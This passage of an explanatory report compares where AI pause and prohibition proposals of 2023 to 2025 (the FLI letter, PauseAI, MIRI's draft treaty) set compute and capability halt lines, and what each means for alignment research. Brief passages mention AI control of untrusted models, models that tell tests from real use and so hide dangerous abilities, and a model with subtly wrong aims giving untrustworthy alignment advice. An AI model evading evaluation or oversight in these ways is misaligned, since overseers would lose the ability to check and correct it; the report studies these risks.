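# Where AI pause and prohibition proposals from 2023 to 2025 drew the halt line

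## What is a halt line, and why does its position matter for alignment research?

Proposals to pause or prohibit AI development would have governments or companies stop building more capable AI systems, either for a fixed time or until someone can show that continuing is safe. Each needs a halt line, the point, however measured, beyond which development must stop. Each also needs a lifting condition, which is what must be true before development may resume. Supporters' concerns include mass unemployment and the misuse of AI to make weapons. The strictest proposals are motivated by the concern that developers might build systems more capable than any human without knowing how to make them do what people want.

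Five documents from 2023 to 2025 show how differently groups placed the halt line. In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The campaign movement PauseAI (2024) proposed, in the 9 October 2024 version of its policy, a global treaty that would hold training at about that level until people know how to build stronger systems safely. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a fictional scenario about a race to build superhuman AI, published online on 3 April 2025. The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence public declaration open for signature, on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg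 Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a report with the full text of a draft treaty.

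*AI 2027* differs from the other four because it is a scenario and makes no demands. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "not a recommendation or exhortation". They wrote two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and only the slowdown contains a halt. The team published its recommendation a year later as *AI 2040: Plan A*. In that plan, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary in the notes to a podcast episode, the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent runaway acceleration, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

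Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold, which Scher and colleagues define as human-level performance across all cognitive domains. They expect AGI to come first.

### How developers build a model

These models are neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training program shows the network examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the research with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides model development into stages, and a halt can apply to any of them.

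In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and yields a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model. They may train it further on selected data or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises those they do not. The reward can come from human judgements or, for mathematics and computer code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

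Inference means running a finished model. When someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip, the company performs inference, and the model's weights don't change. A ban on training therefore leaves every existing model usable unless it also covers inference. Such a ban doesn't completely freeze ability either. Newer "reasoning" systems work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer, and Bengio and colleagues point out that these systems perform better when the operator gives them more computing power during inference.

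### Why compute stands in for capability

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, because most of the arithmetic is on numbers with a decimal point. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper on using such totals in regulation, gives the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Ten thousand of them running at full speed for ten weeks would reach 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 2 × 10^25 that Kokotajlo and colleagues give for GPT-4. Real runs take longer because chips never work at full speed the whole time. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and by 2025 the largest total had probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

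People worry about what a model can do, which a count of training operations measures only indirectly. Drafters use the count because nobody can reliably predict, before a training run, what the finished model will be able to do. Overall performance rises fairly steadily with scale, but individual abilities can appear suddenly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, at which models became abruptly better once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are. Testing the finished model comes too late for a rule meant to stop its training, and tests can miss dangerous abilities because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

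Training compute is easier to use as a halt line than capability, because a developer can estimate it before the run starts and an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it. For a given model design, compute also tracks capability reasonably well, following regularities that researchers call scaling laws. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes the computation in a training run as "a good proxy" for whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4", the phrase used in the 2023 letter. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals made since 2023 and found that most regulate by training compute, though their thresholds ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread.

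Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter to identify models that regulators should examine further. They advise against using a threshold alone to decide which precautions a developer must take. In a halt proposal, crossing the threshold can end a project outright, a much larger role than the one they support.

Post-training weakens the link between training compute and ability. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. They also noted that post-training improvements could be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Since then, developers have drawn a growing share of their gains from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. Bengio and colleagues mention that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores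 higher on a range of tests. A halt line based only on pre-training compute would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

Algorithmic progress also changes what a halt line set in training compute permits. Better training methods let the same compute produce a more capable model, or less compute produce an equally capable one. Scher and colleagues put the historical rate at a threefold reduction each year in the operations needed for a given ability, and Bengio and colleagues give a range of two- to sixfold. At the threefold rate, a run one twenty-seventh the size produces an equally capable model after three years. A line fixed in FLOP (floating-point operations) therefore allows more capable models over time, though not always at an even pace. By an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed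 by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate. This is why their draft restricts research into better algorithms as well as large training runs.

Under a real compute cap, the halt line might slip more slowly than the threefold yearly figure suggests. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They ran small-scale experiments to isolate the contribution of the period's main innovations, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They then compared transformers with an older design, the LSTM, at increasing scale, and found evidence that the gap between them depends on the amount of compute. This suggests that much of the 22,000-fold gain appears only in large runs. If that holds generally, a low cap on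 compute would also hold back some of the benefit of new algorithms. Their experiments cover only pre-training, though, and recent gains have come largely from elsewhere.

### Alignment research and the help AI could give it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and on checking that they do, which is the hard part. In *AI 2027*, the leading company trains its model on a set of written rules but cannot confirm that the training worked. It can only report that the model seems to follow the rules so far. Kokotajlo and colleagues meant this to describe real practice, and like Scher and colleagues, they hold that nobody can open up a network and set its goals by hand. Researchers therefore put models in situations where they might lie or cheat and watch what happens, try different training methods, and attempt to read the network's internal workings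 directly, a field called interpretability.

A lot of alignment research is ordinary research labour, and AI systems could do some of it. When they do part or most of the work, it is called AI-assisted alignment research. The difficulty is that the same labour goes into making AI more powerful. Making a model more honest and making it stronger both involve reading papers, writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. The skills required are not specific to alignment either. Kokotajlo and colleagues divide research skill into engineering, which is designing and carrying out experiments, and "taste", which is knowing which experiments are worth running.

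Suppose a laboratory keeps retraining a model, M, which gets a little better each time. Early on, M can find relevant papers and fix bugs, which saves a few hours a week for both an alignment researcher and a colleague working on M's successor. M is not very dangerous at this stage. If development halted here, the alignment researcher would lose little that she already has, but she would miss out on whatever later versions might have done for her.

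Some versions later, M can take an instruction such as "test whether this model hides its mistakes", build the test, run it overnight and hand in the results, so each alignment researcher now directs something like a team. But the laboratory can also use M to improve training methods, and it is easy to underrate how much this affects the halt line. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the speedup with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. If ordinary progress cuts the compute needed threefold a year, a multiplier of 2 makes that ninefold, and a multiplier of 3, which their fictional company reaches in January 2027, makes it twenty-sevenfold. Diminishing returns would set in at some point. In their example of a hundredfold multiplier, the cost of training a GPT-4-class model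 halves perhaps five to ten times within weeks or months and then levels off, which is still a reduction of about 32 to 1,000 times. M has also picked up skills nobody wanted for their own sake. In the scenario, training a model to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker.

Eventually M chooses its own research questions as well as the best humans do. This version could help most with alignment, since it might find what human researchers have missed. It could also run most of AI development, with each M building the next, and people would struggle to check its work, including on alignment. If its aims were subtly wrong, its advice on aligning its successor would be of little use.

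A higher halt line lets researchers use more capable AI for alignment work, but it also allows more dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues argue that early AGIs may not be able to solve the alignment of superintelligence quickly. Stronger ones would have a better chance, but building them means taking on more of the risk that alignment research is supposed to remove. Scher and colleagues add that the danger changes in kind once a model can substantially automate AI development. Until then, stopping new training is enough. After that, running the model could produce algorithms efficient enough to make up for a limit on hardware, so governments would have to police inference too.

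The usefulness and the danger need not rise at the same speed, however, and there is some reason to fear that the danger rises faster. Reinforcement learning works most easily where a program can check the answer. A program can measure how much a new method speeds up training, but no program can yet certify that a model is honest. But how dangerous M is depends partly on what people let it do. A laboratory could in principle run M under close watch, on alignment problems only, and get useful work even from a model it did not trust. Researchers call this approach AI control. Scher and colleagues doubt that it would succeed, and they doubt even more that anyone could be justifiably confident it had.

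### Four questions for each proposal

Where a proposal leaves alignment researchers depends, then, on more than a number. Four questions bring out the differences.

1. What do the drafters measure? It may be compute, the number of parameters, tested or expected ability, or an outcome. PauseAI combines the first three and lets any one of them trigger the ban. "Superintelligence" is an outcome, and to prohibit its development somebody has to judge in advance which projects lead there.

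2. Where does the line fall? A figure in FLOP means little without its date, since algorithmic progress keeps raising what that figure buys. It also matters whether the line lies above or below the models that already exist, because those models are the ones alignment researchers would still have to work with.

3. What may continue? The candidates are inference on existing models, further post-training of them, narrow systems such as those that read medical images, and research itself. The 2023 letter asked developers to redirect their efforts towards making current systems safer and better aligned. Scher and colleagues would keep today's AI in use, but they would restrict research that contributes to more capable general models, which puts some of the methods that alignment researchers might want out of reach.

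4. What lifts the halt? It could be a date, a technical result, agreement among scientists or public consent. Scher and colleagues suggest, among other conditions, an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems. PauseAI allows that the problem may prove unsolvable, in which case the ban would never end. Where the lifting condition depends on progress in alignment, the position of the line affects how long the halt lasts: researchers with weaker AI to help them may need more years to meet it.

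## What did "more powerful than GPT-4" mean in the 2023 open letter and in PauseAI's demands?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the Future of Life Institute dated its open letter eight days later. GPT-4 was then the strongest model on the market, so a halt line at GPT-4 would have left every existing system running and stopped only the few companies that could train something better. But only OpenAI knew GPT-4's parameter count and the computing power used to train it, because it had published neither. PauseAI later used GPT-4 as its reference point too, but attached numbers to it.

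### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute wanted an immediate pause of at least six months that was public and verifiable and included every key developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter set the same halt line for the voluntary pause and the compulsory one.

During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit and oversee them. The protocols had to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal law. In a footnote, the institute cited a weaker precedent, the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those principles require only that AI systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk", and a system could meet that requirement while reasonable doubt about its safety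 remained.

The institute also asked developers to help policymakers set up regulators for AI, track large pools of computing power, create an auditing and certification system and settle who is liable when AI causes harm. It listed eight qualities that developers' research should improve in existing models, including accuracy, robustness and alignment.

To support its timing, the institute quoted OpenAI, which had recently written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast their training compute grew. The institute replied that this point had arrived, but its proposed pause at GPT-4 would have allowed no growth, whereas OpenAI had contemplated slower growth.

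Yoshua Bengio, who founded the Quebec AI institute Mila, signed on 29 March, a week after the letter's printed date, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The Future of Life Institute said that the letter had leaked onto social media before its embargo ended, and that some people had maliciously added other people's names to the list of signatures. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The prominent signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind did not sign.

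### The phrase never got a definition

Critics immediately objected that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The Future of Life Institute addressed this in its FAQ of 31 March, saying that training compute is a good proxy for power, so a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold". This is a fair reply to the claim that nobody could define the phrase, but the Institute gave no threshold, which left the phrase undefined.

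The institute also described the line differently in each document. The letter drew it at systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, and the FAQ at models "larger" than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments dated 12 April, then applied the pause to experiments that would further scale up the size and general capabilities of the most powerful systems built so far.

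Suppose a laboratory trains a model with half of GPT-4's compute but much better data and methods, and the result beats GPT-4. The letter's wording would rule out that project. The FAQ's wording would allow it because the model is smaller, and the April wording probably would too, because the laboratory is not scaling up size. This difference matters much more once algorithms improve. It may have seemed unimportant in practice in March 2023, when the easiest way to beat GPT-4 was to train a larger model.

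In its brief for governments, the Future of Life Institute wrote far more about compute in general. It argued that compute is easier to measure and govern than talent, data or algorithms, partly because only a few firms make the most advanced chips. It wanted governments to grant access to large amounts of specialised compute only after a full risk assessment. Chip suppliers and cloud companies would have to know who their customers were, and software built into chips would alert regulators to unauthorised large training runs. The institute left the definition of "large" to others, endorsing a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek under which each national AI agency would set its own threshold.

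The vagueness was probably tolerable for a voluntary pause. The Future of Life Institute said it was addressing "a very small pool of actors", and each of those companies would have known whether it was planning a training run to beat GPT-4. But a moratorium enforced by governments needs a limit that inspectors can measure.

### Putting a number on GPT-4

OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders had to estimate it. The brief included a chart with a calculation by Ben Cottier at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The Future of Life Institute reported his estimate that OpenAI used roughly 700% more compute for GPT-4 than Google had used for Minerva, the next largest model, and 7,000% more than OpenAI had used for GPT-3. OpenAI published a figure of about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3. A 7,000% increase is 71 times that amount, or 2.2 ×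 10^25 FLOP, which is close to Epoch's published estimate of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

That estimate is the closest thing to a numerical meaning for the letter's phrase, but it is based on public clues and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The institute published it only to illustrate how fast compute was growing, and never proposed it as the limit.

### Was six months too little?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in *Time* on 29 March 2023 that he had not signed the letter because it understated the danger and asked for too little. (Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, did sign.) Yudkowsky expected that if anyone built a superhumanly capable AI with anything like current methods, everyone would die. He also thought that learning to build one safely could take decades. More than sixty years had passed between the first work on AI and the systems of 2023, and he considered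 half that time a reasonable guess for solving safety.

If both premises are right, a six-month pause achieves very little. Yudkowsky wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He also wanted a ceiling on training compute that would fall over the years, because more efficient algorithms let the same amount of compute produce a better model each year. Neither the letter nor PauseAI's later thresholds fully avoid this problem. He also thought that OpenAI's stated intention to have a future AI do its alignment work should be enough to alarm any sensible person.

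In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute accepted that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but defended the pause as a way to build political will. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, wrote that the purpose was to give societies time to adapt by devising new institutions, designing safety standards and building the capacity to audit new algorithms. In its April brief, the institute added that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while policymakers laid foundations.

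These replies are reasonable if the main problem is a lack of rules, since six months is enough to make a real start on an auditing scheme. They do not answer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody knew how to make a superhuman system safe, so auditors would have no valid test to apply.

The length of the pause was also unclear. The letter called for "at least" six months, but the FAQ describes a pause "for 6 months", which would end after six months regardless of what anyone had learned. In the brief, the institute described its own request as a pause until laboratories had protocols that ensured safety beyond a reasonable doubt, which could take years.

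The short version did have one advantage. When critics worried that other countries would catch up, the Future of Life Institute could answer that six months was not long enough for that. Anyone who asks for a longer pause has to find a different answer, and PauseAI's is a treaty. (Some critics think that a long pause would backfire even so, an argument that belongs with the question of when to halt.)

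The institute's favourite precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. It shows that scientists can stop and restart work, and that their field can prosper afterwards. But those biologists were mostly academics with no products to defend against rivals, while the AI laboratories in 2023 had a lot to lose by stopping first.

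### What the laboratories did next

None of them announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the letter lacked most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Others had also called the letter vague, but OpenAI was the company best placed to supply the missing detail. Altman also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. If that was true, OpenAI was already doing part of what the institute had asked. But he was describing the company's schedule, not making a binding commitment, and outsiders had no way to check his claim.

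Other companies went ahead with new models. The same month, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest then in existence, which would take on the order of 10^25 FLOP to train. In May, within the six months the proposed pause would have covered, Google announced at its developer conference that it was training Gemini, its next flagship model. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, in July.

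At the end of May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that AI carries a risk of human extinction. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) responded that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and that competition had if anything intensified. In September the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) quoted its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, describing the companies as "unable or unwilling" to say when or how they might slow down.

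By then the institute was judging the letter by its effect on politics, where it could cite more results: a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a coming summit in Britain. The letter was only one influence on these events. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed it, complained in his statement for the Future of Life Institute that there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities, but no new laws and no major company committed to transparency about its training data.

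### PauseAI's three tests

PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, asked for a longer pause and a more exact line. It said its pause was "NOT like" the institute's six-month one. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* describes a pause of indeterminate length. Development would resume only once there was "a good enough consensus" that people know how to build aligned AI, however powerful, and have the institutions to do it carefully and democratically.

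The October 2024 version of its proposal gives "more powerful than GPT-4" a definition. For PauseAI, a general AI system counts as more powerful if it meets *any one* of these conditions:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters (a trillion);
- its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it;
- its capabilities are expected to exceed GPT-4's.

Developers could train such a system only if they could guarantee its safety. They would also need permission to train many systems below that level. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear programmes, would have to approve every new training run above a certain size, for which PauseAI suggests a billion parameters. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion, so even a university group training a modest language model from scratch would have to apply.

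PauseAI's limit of 10^25 FLOP is about half the compute that Epoch estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4 (2 × 10^25 FLOP). The ban would therefore cover a repeat of GPT-4's training run, even though its stated aim is to stop systems *more* powerful than GPT-4. If Epoch's estimate is double the true figure, GPT-4 falls exactly on the limit. PauseAI doesn't explain why it set the limit below GPT-4's estimated compute. Perhaps it wanted a margin for error or a round number. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risk, but developers who cross it only take on extra duties.

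By October 2024, however, the compute test was looser than this suggests. GPT-4 was then 19 months old. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a developer could by then have matched GPT-4 with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of PauseAI's limit of 10^25. Although that limit was below the compute used to train GPT-4, a developer using all of it could have built a clearly better model.

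The parameter test can ban weak models, because some networks use only a small fraction of their parameters on each input and can grow enormous without becoming very capable. Google's Switch Transformer reached 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021 and was far weaker than GPT-4, but a trillion-parameter limit would have banned it. OpenAI has never confirmed a parameter count for GPT-4, so nobody outside the company can be sure whether GPT-4 itself exceeds that limit.

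Only the capability test would stop a small but capable model, and PauseAI says that is why the test exists. PauseAI notes that better data, better algorithms and better ways of running a model can all make smaller systems dangerous. It also admits that a cap on capabilities is tricky to enforce because capabilities are hard to predict, which is also why drafters chose to measure compute. Of the three tests, the capability test matches PauseAI's purpose most closely, but a regulator would find it the hardest to apply in advance.

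To address this problem, PauseAI also suggests limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms and "runtime" improvements, and on advances in chips. It worries that somebody might eventually train a superintelligence on consumer hardware for a few thousand dollars. It concedes that software would be harder to police than hardware, which makes the compute test the part of the scheme most likely to work.

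PauseAI does not intend to ban narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. But it deliberately left "narrow" undefined, reasoning that companies would stretch any definition to get their models exempted. Whether a model is banned depends instead on the three tests, so a very large model trained only on protein sequences, for example, would presumably be banned regardless of the group's intent.

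### How PauseAI changed the wording

In February 2025 PauseAI took GPT-4 out of the proposal. The numbers for parameters and compute stayed.

| | October 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems to pause | "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" | "the most powerful general AI systems" |
| Parameters | more than 10^12 | more than 10^12 |
| Training compute | more than 10^25 FLOP | more than 10^25 FLOP |
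| Capability | expected to exceed GPT-4 | expected to exceed 86% on MMLU |
| Route to a treaty | signature by all UN member states | a fast process including the US and China, with no veto for any single country |

MMLU is a test of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so the new threshold is GPT-4's score rounded down, which GPT-4 itself would narrowly exceed. The change made the capability test more concrete, since anyone can run MMLU on a finished model, whereas people can disagree about which abilities count when judging whether a model "exceeds GPT-4".

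The gain is limited because the rule still depends on a score that a developer *expects* before training. MMLU also measures exam-style knowledge, which is weak evidence of whether a model can carry out a long project or break into a computer system, and those abilities worry PauseAI more. A small model trained heavily on exam-style text could score above 86% and be worse than GPT-4 at nearly everything else. A developer trying to avoid the ban could also leave exam material out of the training data and end up with a model that did badly on MMLU but was dangerous in other ways.

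PauseAI's revised wording is odd in places. It now uses the three tests to define "general AI models", so, read literally, a chatbot below all three thresholds is not a general model. PauseAI also added "temporary" before "pause" but kept the passage that says training should never resume if alignment proves unsolvable, so the pause could become permanent.

PauseAI's FAQ has gone through the same change. It once called for a ban on AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and it now asks for a ban on "more powerful general AI systems". PauseAI has not explained the change, but the reason is probably that by 2025 companies were selling many models better than GPT-4, so the old slogan described products that people already used. The new wording doesn't say what the banned systems would be more powerful than, so only the numerical thresholds define the halt line.

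PauseAI had revised its page again by 5 April 2026. Excerpts captured two weeks later show that, under the new version, a sufficiently large coalition of countries could veto the deployment of any superhuman system, even one that scientists agreed was safe. The veto would extend to details such as the system's instructions and values. The excerpts do not cover the training thresholds, so it is uncertain whether the parameter, compute and MMLU figures were kept in the revision. The February 2025 figures are the latest with a firm date.

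More recent statements of the movement's aims are broader and contain no figures. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, its organisers describe the goal as a "robust pause on advanced general-purpose AI development". This wording may suit a campaign better than a figure that needs explaining, but a treaty would still need a figure.

### What alignment researchers would do during the pause

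The Future of Life Institute thought alignment research was short of people and money. Its April brief contrasted nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022 with an estimated 100 or so people working full time on making AI safe and aligned, an estimate it thought was probably too low. It asked for much more public funding for alignment, robustness, and methods for explaining how a model reaches its outputs. It also said that if governments set up national AI laboratories, at least 25% of the resources should go to safety. The institute neither proposed nor ruled out using AI as an assistant or researcher in this work, and under the pause GPT-4 would have stayed available as a tool and something to study.

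The programme could conflict with the halt line, though. Accuracy came first on the institute's list of improvements to existing systems, and a laboratory that made GPT-4 much more accurate through further training during the pause would have produced a system more powerful than GPT-4. That might break the pause under the letter's wording, but it would not under the FAQ's, which covers only larger models. The difference matters in practice to alignment researchers, because much of their work consists of training an existing model further and seeing how its behaviour changes.

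PauseAI gave more thought to whether a pause would leave alignment researchers without suitable systems to study. Some researchers hold that people learn to align powerful systems gradually, by working on slightly stronger ones each time, and that a complete halt would end this learning. PauseAI gives this as one reason for letting the agency approve certain training runs above the line, so that researchers can "learn from bigger systems" if someone can assure the systems' safety.

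The proviso makes this close to circular, since researchers want the bigger system to find out how to make such systems safe. It works only if the next model's safety is much easier to establish than a superintelligence's, which may well be true. PauseAI says in its FAQ that current models are no existential threat and that most of the next ones probably won't be either. An agency that agreed could approve a series of small steps and check each one before the next. But it would have to interpret "guaranteed" loosely, and PauseAI's standard shifts between a guarantee, "provably safe" AI and a good enough consensus. Nobody can currently prove that even a small language model will always behave as intended, so an agency that required proof would approve nothing above the line.

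Like the institute, PauseAI gives AI no explicit role in solving alignment. Existing models would mostly remain legal, so researchers could still use them, but restrictions on publishing runtime improvements might keep those models from becoming more useful as assistants. If safety can't be assured and alignment research makes too little progress, PauseAI suggests that people could try to augment human intelligence with other technologies.

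## Why does MIRI's draft agreement set its limit at 10^24 FLOP?

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's limit and about three times the training compute of GPT-3, a model from 2020. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the text, deliberately set the limit below the training compute of frontier models. According to them, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025.

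The parties would be states, led by the United States and China, which would form the first Executive Council and each hold a veto over its decisions. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would run inspections and adjust the technical limits. The treaty text defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so Scher and colleagues added a presumption that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A developer could not rebut this by arguing that its model was harmless.

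### What the thresholds forbid

The draft defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The rules for a run depend on how much compute it uses and whether the model already exists.

| Compute used in the run | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| below 10^22 FLOP | no permission needed | no permission needed |
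| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | permission needed, approved methods only | permission needed, approved methods only |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | permission needed, approved methods only | banned |
| above 10^24 FLOP | banned | banned |

To get permission, a developer would hand over its training code, give supervised access to its training data and estimate the total compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and agree in writing, so either country could block a training run, including one at a university in the other country. The inspectors would also check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist maintained by the Technical Body. During the run, the body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

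The limit for existing models is tighter because many of them were already trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, whatever the developer calls it. Without that rule, a company could take a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and legally continue its pre-training with another 9 × 10^23. Developers have also published the weights of many of these models, and nobody can recall the published copies. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using these models and try only to prevent large modifications.

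The 10^23 FLOP limit on fine-tuning restricts the largest models most. Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb was that fine-tuning took about 1% of pre-training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, 1% is 3 × 10^22, which a developer could use with permission. For GPT-4 it is about 2 × 10^23, twice the limit. The limit applies to each run, and the draft does not say whether several runs on the same model add up. Inspectors could refuse a suspicious series of runs between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, but they would not be notified of a series of runs below 10^22.

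### Why the line is below the frontier

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they limit compute instead because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. That uncertainty also affects where they set the limit. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, given while the draft was still in progress, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver knows that the edge is getting closer but not where it is, so braking early makes sense. The world would lose some useful AI if the limit were too low, but might lose everything if it were too high.

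This argument alone would justify almost any limit, however low. Experience with existing models is why the limit isn't lower. Scher and colleagues judge that models trained with 10^24 FLOP using mid-2025 algorithms are below the level where they would expect danger, and models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless to them.

MIRI also wanted a buffer, since better algorithms and data let developers do more with each FLOP. It describes 10^24 as slightly below the compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, its successor DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's publicly downloadable gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). But these models used unusually little compute for their capability. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by then, so the limit is three to five times below MIRI's examples and about a hundred times below the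 largest runs. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, as it has historically, a hundredfold margin would last about four years.

The other consideration is automated AI research. Scher and colleagues state that the agreement aims to stop progress before anyone creates an AGI that could do AI research, because governments would then have to police inference as well as training. Some forecasters they cite give median dates between 2028 and 2033 for reaching that point.

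Inference is much harder to inspect than training. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs far more communication between chips than inference does. If inspectors connected chips with low-bandwidth cables, the chips could still run a chatbot but could not usefully train a large model. But an inspector who sees chips running a model can't easily tell whether it is answering customers' questions or designing its successor. Scher pointed out a similar problem with monitoring researchers. There are few enough leading AI researchers that governments could plausibly track them, but tracking them stops helping once AI systems do most of the research.

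This is a good argument for stopping early, but it has more to do with the date of the agreement than with the figure of 10^24. In August 2025, by the drafters' assessment, existing models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the path to superintelligence just by running. A limit of 10^26 would have met the aim on that day, so the gap between 10^26 and 10^24 is a safety margin. How much margin the world needs depends on how fast algorithms improve and how well the agreement slows that improvement. The drafters don't claim to know, and they call their numbers best guesses that need further study.

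Scher and colleagues cite arms treaties that set limits below what the parties already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. MIRI's draft is less demanding in one respect, because models already trained above the limit would keep running.

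### How long would sixteen chips take?

Enforcing a cap on training requires knowing where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and would require any cluster with more power than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

The number makes sense next to the training thresholds. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many, 1.98 × 10^15, on the less precise 8-bit numbers (FP8) that developers can also use for training. Scher and colleagues assume FP8 and chips that do useful work half the time, which they call realistic but optimistic. The calculation is then:

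- 16 chips × 1.98 × 10^15 = 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP a second at full speed
- half of that = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP a second
- 10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, or two years

The draft counts either the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not halve its official FLOP total by using 8-bit numbers.

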